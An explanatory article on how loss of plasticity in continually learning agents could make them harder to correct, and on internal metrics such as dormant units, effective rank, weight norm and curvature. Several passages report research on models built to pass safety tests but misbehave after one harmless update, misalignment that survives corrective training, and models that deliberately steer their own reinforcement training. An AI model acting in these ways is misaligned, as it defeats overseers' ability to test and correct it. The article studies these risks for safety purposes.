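# Internal metrics that could warn that a continually learning agent is losing correctability

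## What it means for a continually learning agent to stay correctable

Loss of plasticity is a gradual decline in a neural network's ability to learn from new data after earlier training. Researchers mostly study it as a performance problem, because a system must keep learning to keep up with a changing world. It also matters for safety, because developers remove unwanted behaviour from AI systems largely by training them further, which works only if the network can still learn. Researchers have proposed several internal measurements as signs of the decline, including the share of a network's units that have become inactive and the overall size of its weights. In principle, developers could use these measurements as a warning that an agent (an AI system that acts on a task, for instance by editing code) is becoming harder to correct.

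### Training, freezing and learning in use

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs examples and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the wanted ones. For each weight, the training program computes a gradient: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction and repeats the step with a fresh batch of examples:

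$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient on the current batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. If a weight has a gradient of 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.02. If the gradient is 0, the weight doesn't change, however wrong the outputs are. A network whose gradients are 0 for most weights on most examples can hardly learn. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the results of a system's own actions instead of supplying right answers, usually changes the weights by the same kind of step.

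Developers normally finish training a large language model before anyone uses it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations with users don't change the weights, and developers release a new version only after collecting feedback, retraining and retesting. People therefore use the same model that evaluators tested. Continual learning removes the freeze. The Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, CodeBot no longer has the weights that evaluators tested.

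Some real products already come close to learning continually. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each version before release, so the model is still briefly frozen. The training has also produced bad habits. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training program discarded those examples rather than penalising them. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor dealt with each habit by changing the reward and continuing to train, which is a small example of correcting a learner that stays in use.

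Memory kept in text doesn't change a model's weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's name or consults an uploaded file reads that information as part of its input. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that what a model learns within a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless another component stores it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches how far long inputs, good summaries and detailed documentation might substitute for learning in the weights, given that weight updates during use tend to damage what a model already knows. Text memory is much easier to correct. A developer can delete a harmful note from a file, but nobody knows how to cut a harmful habit out of a network's weights with the same confidence, so the developer has to train it away.

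### The trainers' last word

Safety training usually comes late, and the weights don't change after it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety interventions and argues that continual learning eliminates it. Every update made during deployment comes after the last safety intervention, and the data for those updates come from whatever work people bring to the agent, which no one has selected for safety. A keynote abstract, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), observes that many existing evaluation and alignment methods assume a single static base model.

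An agent's safety behaviour can erode without an attacker, because it sits in the same weights that keep changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this might happen to CodeBot. Users often push back when CodeBot refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate purpose. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, thousands of these exchanges shift the point at which CodeBot refuses.

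More thorough testing before release cannot close the gap, because a test of outputs does not reveal how a network will respond to its next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved this with a simple construction. Take two successive layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, multiply the first by an invertible matrix $A$ and the second by its inverse:

$$(W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

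The altered network gives exactly the same output as the original for every input, so no test of its answers can distinguish the two. But its gradients differ, and one can choose $A$ so that a single training step on harmless data makes the network produce a forbidden output. Bakman and colleagues also deliberately trained language models to pass the standard safety tests but misbehave after one harmless update. Passing those tests therefore does not guarantee that a model will stay safe after an update, though the result does not show how often ordinary training produces such models.

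Later learning can override what trainers taught an agent, and how much this matters depends on how far the agent can drift. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded, legible updates, such as notes in a text file, from unbounded changes to weights that nobody can read, and predicts that most of the danger will come from the weight changes. Trainers can also retrain the agent. The essay describes a hypothetical model that undergoes a little character training each day before it returns to work, and it lists quick retraining after an observed failure among the possible benefits of continual learning. It adds that continual learning methods that work for capabilities may not work for alignment.

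If an agent learns continually, its trainers make a long series of small corrections instead of one final intervention, and the network keeps learning between them. Safety then depends on whether later corrections work as well as the first.

### Plasticity, correctability and corrigibility

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data after earlier training. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) say a trained network has lost plasticity when it adapts poorly to new tasks, often worse than a network with fresh random weights after the same amount of training. They note that researchers measure plasticity by learning speed, by the performance a network reaches on a fixed training budget, or by comparison with a fresh network.

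Trainability is the measurable side of plasticity: how far a fixed amount of further training lowers the loss on a given task. Wang and colleagues express it as a proportion of the starting loss,

$$\mathcal{G}^{(k)} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_k)]}{\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the loss before training and $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_k)]$ the average loss after $k$ steps, taken over the random choice of batches. (If the starting loss is already zero, they set the gain to zero.) Suppose a hundred steps take one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from a loss of 2.0 to 1.0, and another from 0.2 to 0.05. The second has the smaller absolute drop but the higher trainability, 0.75 against 0.5. The figure always belongs to a particular task, so a network can be trainable on one body of data and nearly stuck on another.

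Catastrophic forgetting is the opposite failure, in which new training destroys old abilities or behaviour. Designers have to trade one off against the other. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), like much other work, calls this the stability-plasticity dilemma.

Corrective training is further training that aims to remove an unwanted behaviour or restore a wanted one. Correctability is how fully, quickly and lastingly an agent's behaviour changes in response. A falling loss is not enough to show that an agent is correctable, because its behaviour must also change. An agent that learns every correction but loses it within a week has poor correctability.

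Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, which is different from correctability. An agent might do nothing to hinder its retraining and still barely change, because its network has lost much of its ability to learn. Another agent might have a network that learns readily but behave in ways that keep training from changing the habit it targets. Evidence about either property is therefore weak evidence about the other.

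Loss of plasticity is a safety concern because an agent could drift into bad behavior and then be hard to correct. A complete and uniform loss would be harmless in a well-behaved agent, or even welcome, since a network that cannot learn cannot pick up bad habits. But the loss is usually gradual (*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) defines loss of trainability as a progressive decline), and trainability varies with the task. Although neither outcome is inevitable, an agent could keep enough trainability to drift with its daily work but too little to learn from the examples its trainers use to correct it, or it could acquire a bad habit first and lose plasticity afterwards.

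There is a more abstract account of plasticity as well, which leaves networks out. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions:

$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda,\mathcal{E}) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\; I(O_{a:b}\rightarrow A_{c:d})$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the agent and $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of environments it might face. $O_{a:b}$ and $A_{c:d}$ are its observations over one stretch of time and its actions over another. $I$ is a generalised form of directed information. It adds up how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about each action, given the earlier history. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity. A chatbot with frozen weights has plasticity above zero if it answers different questions differently, so the term covers more than learning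 in the weights, though Abel and colleagues mention a variant that replaces the agent's actions with its internal parameters.

In the same framework, empowerment is the influence of an agent's actions on what it later observes. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same intervals cannot together exceed a fixed limit. They illustrate this tradeoff with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse gets the most new information but has no control. In the room at the other end, the lever fully determines the light, so the mouse has full control but gets no new information.

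Trainers are part of an agent's environment, so their power to correct the agent is part of its plasticity in this sense. The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It limits plasticity and power only over matching intervals, so an agent can alternate between phases of learning and phases of control. It also limits only their sum, so a network that loses plasticity need not gain power and can be low on both.

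### Four ways a correction can fail

Suppose CodeBot has begun to comply with requests it should refuse, and its developer trains it on several thousand examples of proper refusals. This training can fail to correct CodeBot in four ways.

The loss on those examples may hardly fall. This is loss of plasticity, where training barely changes the network's answers. Wang and colleagues note that in severe cases the learning curve is flat. At least this failure shows up in the training record, so the developer finds out about it.

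The loss may also fall while the behaviour persists in situations nobody tested. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes trainability from generalisability and observes that a model can keep updating yet fail to apply what it learns to unseen cases. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report an example from safety training in *Conditional misalignment*. They took language models that had picked up broad misbehaviour from training on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct. The models could then look well behaved on standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure-code data.

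Later training can also overwrite a correction that worked at first. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small language model from 2023, on medicine, law and programming in turn, with 5,000 ordinary examples for each. A combined score for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. The model lost some of its original safety training rather than a later correction, but both are changes to the same weights, and there is no obvious reason why a correction should last longer. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats this kind of loss as a structural property of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, because it occurs even with harmless data.

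Finally, the agent may act to make the training less effective. In reinforcement learning, a model produces much of its own training data, and Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models they had trained for the purpose could influence the outcome of training by changing their behaviour.

The internal metrics bear directly on only one of these failures, the one where training does not reduce the loss. They describe a network's units, features, weights and gradients, which affect whether a gradient step can reduce the loss. Even for this failure, some of the metrics can mislead, particularly those computed without regard to what the network has to learn.

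The metrics bear at most indirectly on the other three failures, any of which can occur while the readings look healthy. The model that Guo and colleagues trained was clearly still learning, since its average score on medical, legal and programming tests rose from 38.2 to 62.7 during the same training that halved its safety score. A measure of plasticity would probably not have raised an alarm, and a less plastic network might have kept more of its safety behaviour. The metrics would probably also miss misbehaviour that survives in untested situations, because the corrective loss has already fallen and the network has shown that it can learn. If an agent works against its training, the metrics might help by elimination. When corrective training stalls while the gradients and units look healthy, the developer has reason to suspect a cause other than lost plasticity, though the metrics will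 not identify it.

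## How the internal metrics are defined and measured

Each internal metric is a number that a developer computes from one checkpoint, usually after running some data through it. The agent's network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum, $z$, through an activation function. The result is the unit's output, or activation. One common activation function, ReLU, returns $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The outputs of all the units in a layer are that layer's features.

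The metrics differ in the data they require. The share of dormant units and the effective rank of the features depend only on inputs and weights, and the weight norm depends only on weights. Wang and colleagues call such metrics label-agnostic, because they don't require the answers the network is supposed to learn. Measuring curvature does require those answers, because curvature is a property of the loss. So does measuring optimization readiness, which combines the strength and reliability of the gradient. A developer can compute a label-agnostic metric on an agent's daily traffic before anyone has decided what to correct, but for a given set of inputs, its value is the same whether the correction would be easy or hard.

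### Dormant units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by its average activity, divided by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. Suppose a layer has four units with average activities of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The layer average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average activity, and with a threshold of 0.1 one of the four units is dormant.

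Dormancy should hinder learning because a silent ReLU unit blocks the gradient. For a single example, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the unit's incoming weights $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = \delta_i\,\mathbb{1}[z_i>0]\,x$$

where $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output, and the middle factor is 1 if $z_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z_i$ is negative for every input, the incoming weights never receive a gradient. Neither do the outgoing weights, because their gradients are proportional to the unit's output. Training can then revive the unit only indirectly, if earlier layers or the data change enough to push $z_i$ above zero.

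The score is relative to the layer's average activity, so if every unit's activity falls by a factor of a thousand, no score changes. If one unit in a layer of four has an average activity of 100 and the others have 1, the layer average is 25.75 and the three ordinary units score about 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, those three count as dormant, though they may be working exactly as they did before the fourth unit's activity grew.

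Researchers also use different thresholds, so dormant fractions from different papers are not directly comparable. Sokar and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0 when they first tracked dormancy. In most of their experiments with resetting dormant units, they set it to 0.1 because agents scored better with it than with 0 or 0.025. Wang and colleagues also use 0.1, while *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* uses 0.01.

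With activation functions other than ReLU, dormancy is weaker evidence that a unit has stopped learning. Many language models use GeLU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If a GeLU unit's $z$ stays close to 0, its output is also close to 0 and its score is low, but the slope there is one half, so gradients still reach its incoming weights. If $z$ is about −0.75, the output is about −0.17, which might well put its score above the threshold, but the slope is almost zero. For GeLU networks, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* treats a dormant unit as one that contributes comparatively little to its layer, which is a weaker claim than saying the unit is inactive. Even with ReLU, a unit that outputs 0.01 on every input, in a layer whose average activity is 1, is dormant at a threshold of 0.1, although its slope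 is 1.

Units with a tanh activation, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, can also fail when their output is near either extreme, because the function is almost flat there and passes back hardly any gradient. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the dormancy score misses these units because their activation is high. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, describe a corresponding measure that counts the tanh units whose output is within a small distance of either extreme. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) objects more broadly that in newer architectures the size of a unit's activation often doesn't reflect how much the unit can still learn.

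The choice of data can matter as much as the threshold. A unit in a coding assistant might be active only when a request concerns malware. It would be dormant on a week of ordinary programming questions but among the most active units in its layer on a set of refusal examples. In reinforcement learning, researchers may measure activity on the replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience that it already trains on. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* instead uses text in Vietnamese, a language its models had not seen during their main training. To assess correctability, it is natural to measure activity on the inputs the correction will use.

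A small sample can make a rarely active unit look dead. Dohare and colleagues count a ReLU unit as dead if it outputs zero on every one of 2,000 random images. A unit that is active on one image in 10,000 has about an 82% chance of meeting that definition.

Averaging over the whole network can also hide a local problem. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* found that more than 95% of the units in one layer were dormant in a 9-layer language model with 53 million weights outside its embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). Because the layers are equally wide, that layer alone would add only about 11 percentage points to the network-wide share of dormant units. Developers who track the network-wide share should probably track each layer's share too.

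Measuring the dormant fraction takes little compute because it needs only forward passes, in which the network computes its outputs without calculating gradients. The Vietnamese sample contained about 524,000 tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the models trained on between language changes.

The firing rate, a closely related measure, is the share of inputs on which a unit is active. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) count the units that are active less than 1% of the time. The two measures can classify the same unit differently. A ReLU unit that outputs 100 on one input in 200 and 0 on the rest has a firing rate of only 0.5%, but its average activity is 0.5, so it would not be dormant in the four-unit layer above. A unit with a tiny positive output on every input has a firing rate of 100% but may well be dormant.

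### Effective rank

A layer can have plenty of active units that all do much the same thing, and effective rank is a measure of this redundancy. To compute it, a developer runs $n$ inputs through the network and writes down the features for each input as one row of a matrix $\Phi$. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, $\sigma_k$. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues turn these strengths into shares and take the exponential of their entropy:

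$$p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},\qquad \operatorname{erank}(\Phi)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big)$$

For singular values of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is about 0.56, and the effective rank is about 1.75. The effective rank would be exactly 2 if the two values were equal, and 1 if the smaller one were zero.

A layer can use only the differences between inputs that the previous layer's features preserve. If two units always have the same output, the next layer gets one quantity from them instead of two. Dohare and colleagues suggest that training finds a low-rank solution to the current task, which limits what the network can represent when the next task begins. They add that low rank is not a problem in itself, since gradient training seems to favour low-rank solutions. A well-trained network may have dropped distinctions its task doesn't need, and the rank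 alone doesn't show whether the next task needs them.

Several different quantities have similar names. Wang and colleagues also report a 99% energy rank, the smallest number of patterns that together account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) uses "effective rank" for the smallest number that accounts for more than 99% of the plain sum of the singular values. For singular values of 10 and 1, the entropy formula gives about 1.36, the energy rank is 1 and the plain-sum version is 2. A fall from 200 to 150 under one definition is weak evidence of what the others would show.

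The result also depends on the layer and the sample. Wang and colleagues measure the last layer before the output, whereas Dohare and colleagues report an average for the network. Effective rank cannot exceed the number of inputs or the number of units, so a sample of 128 inputs gives at most 128, however wide the layer is. Varied inputs usually give a higher rank than near-duplicates, so a developer comparing checkpoints has to use the same inputs for each. The measurement requires a set of forward passes plus the decomposition, which takes roughly $n \times d \times \min(n,d)$ operations, up to a constant factor, for $n$ inputs and $d$ units. The decomposition is easy for 2,000 inputs and 2,000 units, and takes about eight times as many operations if both numbers double.

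### Weight norm

The weight norm is the simplest of the metrics, since it needs no data at all. The usual version is the square root of the sum of the squared weights,

$$\|\theta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j\theta_j^2}$$

and a common alternative is the average absolute value of a weight. They weigh large values differently. Four weights of 1 have a norm of 2 and an average size of 1, while one weight of 2 and three zeros have the same norm but half the average size.

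Large weights can hinder learning in more than one way. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that weight norm tends to rise with sharpness, and that large weights can saturate parts of a network, so that a step of a given size changes the output less than it would have at the start of training. Dohare and colleagues emphasise instability. Weights multiply the gradients that pass through them, so growing weights can produce growing gradients and erratic steps.

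Normalisation layers bring in a different mechanism. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed average and spread, and *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) lists it with batch normalisation and qk-norm among the components that make networks scale-invariant. If normalisation comes directly after a layer, doubling all that layer's weights $w$ doubles its outputs, the normalisation cancels the doubling, and the loss stays the same. In general $L(cw)=L(w)$ for any positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

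$$\nabla L(cw)=\frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w)$$

so the gradient at the doubled weights is half as large. Suppose the weights have a norm of 10, the gradient has a norm of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step moves the weights by 0.1, or 1% of their size. After doubling, the weights have a norm of 20 and the gradient a norm of 0.5, so a step moves them by 0.05, or 0.25% of their size. The relative step has fallen to a quarter, although nobody has touched the learning rate and the network still gives the same answers.

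The factor of four holds for plain gradient descent. Most large models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Halving the gradient therefore barely changes the step's length, and doubling the weights only halves the relative step. The argument is also less exact for the many transformers (the architecture behind most language models) that normalise before each block of layers rather than after it. In these models, a block's output is added to a running total before the next normalisation, so doubling one block's weights changes its share of the total and therefore the network's answers.

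Gradients can grow or shrink as the weight norm grows, depending on whether the network has normalisation layers. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) trained two networks, identical except that one had layer normalisation, on images with random labels that kept changing. The weights and gradients both grew rapidly in the network without layer normalisation, while in the other network the weights grew but the gradients shrank.

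The weight norm is hard to compare across networks. In a ReLU network without normalisation, multiplying a layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the norm but not the outputs. The norm is therefore usually compared with its value earlier in the same network's training. It also depends on which weights are included. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* leaves out the embeddings, which hold about two thirds of the weights in its 53-million-parameter model, so including them could hide changes in the rest. A norm that stops growing can be a bad sign, since the weights also stop growing when every unit in the network has saturated and no gradients flow back.

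### Curvature

Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian contains all of this information:

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Researchers summarize them as a single number in different ways. Sharpness is the largest curvature. Hessian rank is the number of directions with appreciable curvature. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, usually excluding directions with zero curvature.

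The condition number matters because all directions share one learning rate. Take a loss with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and curvatures of 100 and 1:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(100x^2+y^2\right)$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies $x$ by $1-0.01\times100=0$ and $y$ by $1-0.01\times1=0.99$. The error in $x$ disappears in one step, but the error in $y$ shrinks by only 1% a step, so removing 99% of it takes 459 steps. Raising the learning rate doesn't help much, because above $2/100=0.02$ every step increases the error in $x$. Sharpness therefore sets the largest safe step, and the ratio of the two curvatures determines how slow learning in the flat direction must be. A correction that depends mainly on flat directions may need far more training than the developer has planned.

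Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a network with lower rank, meaning fewer curved directions, has fewer ways to explore its weight space and learn a new task. For example, small changes to a dead ReLU unit's weights don't change the loss, so those directions have neither slope nor curvature. But zero curvature alone doesn't prevent learning, because a straight slope has no curvature and gradient descent can still follow it.

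The 99% rule can also distort the count. For curvatures of 100 and 1, the larger makes up 100/101 of the total, just over 99%, so the Hessian has an effective rank of 1 by Lewandowski and colleagues' definition. The count leaves out the flat direction, which needed 459 steps. If the smaller curvature stays at 1 while the larger rises from 50 to 100, the effective rank falls from 2 to 1, although no direction has lost curvature.

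Curvature depends on the data as well as the weights. Lewandowski and colleagues measure the rank of the Hessian at the start of each new task, and they note that the Hessian changes at that moment only because the data have changed. The same checkpoint can therefore have different Hessian ranks on an agent's daily work and on a set of corrective examples.

The exact Hessian is impractical to compute for a large model because its number of entries is the square of the number of weights. Wang and colleagues could compute it for a network with two hidden layers of five units each, but they approximated it for their handwritten-digit classifier, which has about 100,000 weights and therefore about 10 billion Hessian entries. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, which would take up almost 200 exabytes at four bytes each.

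Iterative methods can find the largest eigenvalue without storing the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying it by a vector. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) explains why these methods are hard to use on language models. The methods may need hundreds of rounds and sometimes fail to converge, and the fast attention code that large models rely on usually lacks the second derivatives they require. As a result, most earlier studies stopped at around 10 million weights. The methods are also of little use for measuring rank because, as Lewandowski and colleagues point out, they efficiently find the extreme eigenvalues but not the large group in the middle that can determine the rank.

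To estimate rank, Lewandowski and colleagues replace the Hessian with a sum built from the gradients $g_i$ of $M$ individual examples:

$$\hat H=\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i g_i^\top = GG^\top$$

The columns of $G$ are the gradients. $GG^\top$ is as large as the Hessian, but it has the same rank as $G^\top G$, which has only $M$ rows and columns. With the 128 examples that Wang and colleagues use, $G^\top G$ has 16,384 entries. The estimated rank can never exceed $M$, so Lewandowski and colleagues divide it by the maximum possible rank and compare only relative changes. In a network small enough to check, their approximation was accurate over the first few tasks. It was somewhat less accurate after plasticity had declined, but still followed the trend. The approximation counts the independent directions of the examples' gradients, which may differ from the directions in which the loss curves.

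### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues get around the Hessian by asking how large a step the network can take before the loss goes up. They take the update direction $\Delta\theta$ that training would use next, find the smallest learning rate that makes the loss rise, and convert it into a curvature:

$$\eta_c=\inf\{\eta>0: L(\theta-\eta\,\Delta\theta)>L(\theta)\},\qquad \lambda_c=\frac{2}{\eta_c}$$

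The program starts with a guess for $\eta_c$. If a step of that size lowers the loss, the program doubles it until the loss rises; if the step raises the loss, the program halves it until the loss falls. The last two step sizes bracket $\eta_c$, and repeatedly halving the bracket narrows it to within about 6%.

In the two-weight example, suppose $x$ and $y$ both start at 1 and the first guess is 0.01. Steps of 0.01 and 0.02 lower the loss, and a step of 0.04 raises it. Steps of 0.03, 0.025, 0.0225 and 0.02125 also raise it, so the critical step is between 0.02 and 0.02125. The midpoint gives a critical sharpness of about 97, close to the true sharpness of 100, after seven evaluations of the loss. Later measurements start from the previous result, and Kalra and colleagues typically need only five or six forward passes.

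Critical sharpness is the curvature along the path that training is about to take, which is not always the sharpest direction. If the loss is quadratic and training uses plain gradient descent, it equals a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$,

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\sum_i c_i^2\lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

where $c_i$ is the part of the gradient that points along direction $i$. It can therefore never exceed the true sharpness in this case, and it equals the true sharpness when the gradient points along the sharpest direction. Once the example has removed its error in $x$, the gradient points entirely along $y$ and critical sharpness drops from about 100 to 1. The Hessian hasn't changed at all.

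The method scales to models that people use. Kalra and colleagues applied it to published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, and found that critical sharpness fell quickly early in training and then rose for the rest of training. Their measurements were approximate because they had to use batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones and lacked the optimiser's saved state, which they rebuilt over 100 steps before measuring over the next 100.

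Sharpness also depends on the learning rate. At a constant learning rate $\eta$, it tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then hover there. If developers lower the learning rate, as they usually do late in training, that level rises, and sharpness tends to rise with it. An increase in sharpness might therefore reflect the training schedule rather than a loss of correctability. Critical sharpness substitutes only for sharpness and doesn't measure the number of curved directions or the ratio between them.

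Relative critical sharpness, a variant of the method, tests how far the weights can move along one task's update direction before the loss on another task rises. It measures the risk of forgetting rather than plasticity. Kalra and colleagues used it to estimate what share of the data in later training on mathematics should come from the original training data. Their estimate was about 70%, and in test runs a share of about 60% gave a good balance between mathematics and general knowledge. A developer could use it to estimate how large a step of daily learning an agent can take before its loss on refusal examples begins to rise.

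### Kernel rank, attention and output entropy

The empirical neural tangent kernel is a table of how training on one input would change the output on another. For a network $f_\theta$ with a single output, the entry for inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ is the inner product of their gradients:

$$K_{ij}=\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i),\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j)\rangle$$

If two inputs have the same gradient, a small parameter update cannot raise the output on one and lower it on the other. When the kernel has low rank, many inputs are linked in this way. This could matter for a correction that has to separate similar requests, such as harmful and harmless questions about the same chemical. Computing the full kernel requires a gradient for every output on every input, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Wang and colleagues omitted the kernel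 for their ten-output digit classifier because the results would not have been directly comparable.

Attention-head entropy measures how evenly a transformer's attention head spreads its attention over earlier positions in the text. The head's weights $p_i$ on those positions sum to 1, and their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, is high when the weights are nearly even and low when a few positions take almost all the weight. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* calls a head lazy if its average entropy is above 90% of the maximum and collapsed if it is below 10%. For the text lengths the paper uses, a collapsed head is about as concentrated as one that divides its attention evenly between two positions or fewer, and a lazy head is as diffuse as one that spreads it evenly over some 500 or more. A lazy head mostly averages its input, so it can supply little information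 specific to the current word. Other research has linked collapsed heads to unstable training. The paper measures the same models' attention on Russian, one of its training languages, and their dormancy on Vietnamese.

Output entropy applies the same formula to the probabilities an agent assigns to its possible answers or actions. It matters mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from answers it has tried. If an agent complies with a harmful request 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, its output entropy is about 0.06, and eight attempts have only an 8% chance of producing a refusal that trainers can reward. Showing the agent a correct refusal avoids this problem, because the standard loss produces a strong error signal at the output when the correct answer has a probability of only 1%. Low output entropy can therefore stall reinforcement learning on a checkpoint that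 training on demonstrations can still correct.

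## What theory says the metrics can predict

An internal metric can serve as a warning only if it predicts how well the next round of training will work. Wang and colleagues used proofs and experiments to examine whether internal metrics can do this. They measured trainability by the $k$-step gain, the fraction of a task's loss that $k$ gradient steps remove, and asked whether a network could have excellent metric readings and still have a gain of 0.

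### A network with rich features that cannot learn

Wang and colleagues proved that it could by constructing one. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output,

$$f(x)=v^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$$

where $W$ holds the hidden units' incoming weights and $v$ their outgoing weights. The task has $n$ inputs. Input number $i$ is a list of $n$ numbers with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, so a unit's output on that input is simply its $i$-th incoming weight, or 0 if that weight is negative.

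With $n=100$, each of the first 98 inputs activates its own unit with strength ½. All the other incoming weights are −1, so inputs 99 and 100 activate no units. The outgoing weights are all 0, so the network outputs 0 on every input. The target outputs are 0 on the first 98 inputs, +1 on input 99 and −1 on input 100.

Training does not change this network. The output is already right on the first 98 inputs, so there is no error to pass back. The output is wrong on the last two, but every ReLU unit outputs zero there, which blocks the gradient. The gradient is exactly zero on each individual example, so the k-step gain is 0 for any number of steps, learning rate or batch size.

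The rank metrics nevertheless look excellent. The features have 98 equally strong independent directions, so their effective rank is 98 out of a possible 100 (in general, $n-2$ out of $n$). The 99% energy rank is also 98 for both the features and the neural tangent kernel.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues took a network with random incoming weights, each $+\sqrt{2/n}$ or $-\sqrt{2/n}$ with equal probability, and outgoing weights of 0. One gradient step on the whole dataset changes its outputs from 0 to

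$$f_1=\eta\,G\,y,\qquad G=\tfrac1n\Phi\Phi^\top\approx\lambda(J+I),\qquad \lambda=\frac{M}{2n^2}$$

Here $y$ is the list of labels, $\Phi$ the feature matrix, $M$ the number of hidden units, $J$ a matrix of ones and $I$ the identity matrix. The labels sum to zero, so $Jy=0$ and $Gy\approx\lambda y$. One step with a learning rate of $1/\lambda$ therefore brings the outputs close to the labels. By the theorem, this step removes at least a fraction $1-1/c$ of the loss with probability $1-\delta$ if the layer has at least a constant times $n^2c\ln(2n/\delta)$ units.

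Under the same approximation, the random network's ranks are lower than the stuck network's, so a developer who chose the network with the higher value of either rank would pick the one that cannot learn. For $n=100$ and a very wide layer, the effective rank of the features is about 88 for the random network and 98 for the stuck one. The 99% energy rank of the tangent kernel is 1 for the random network and 98 for the stuck one.

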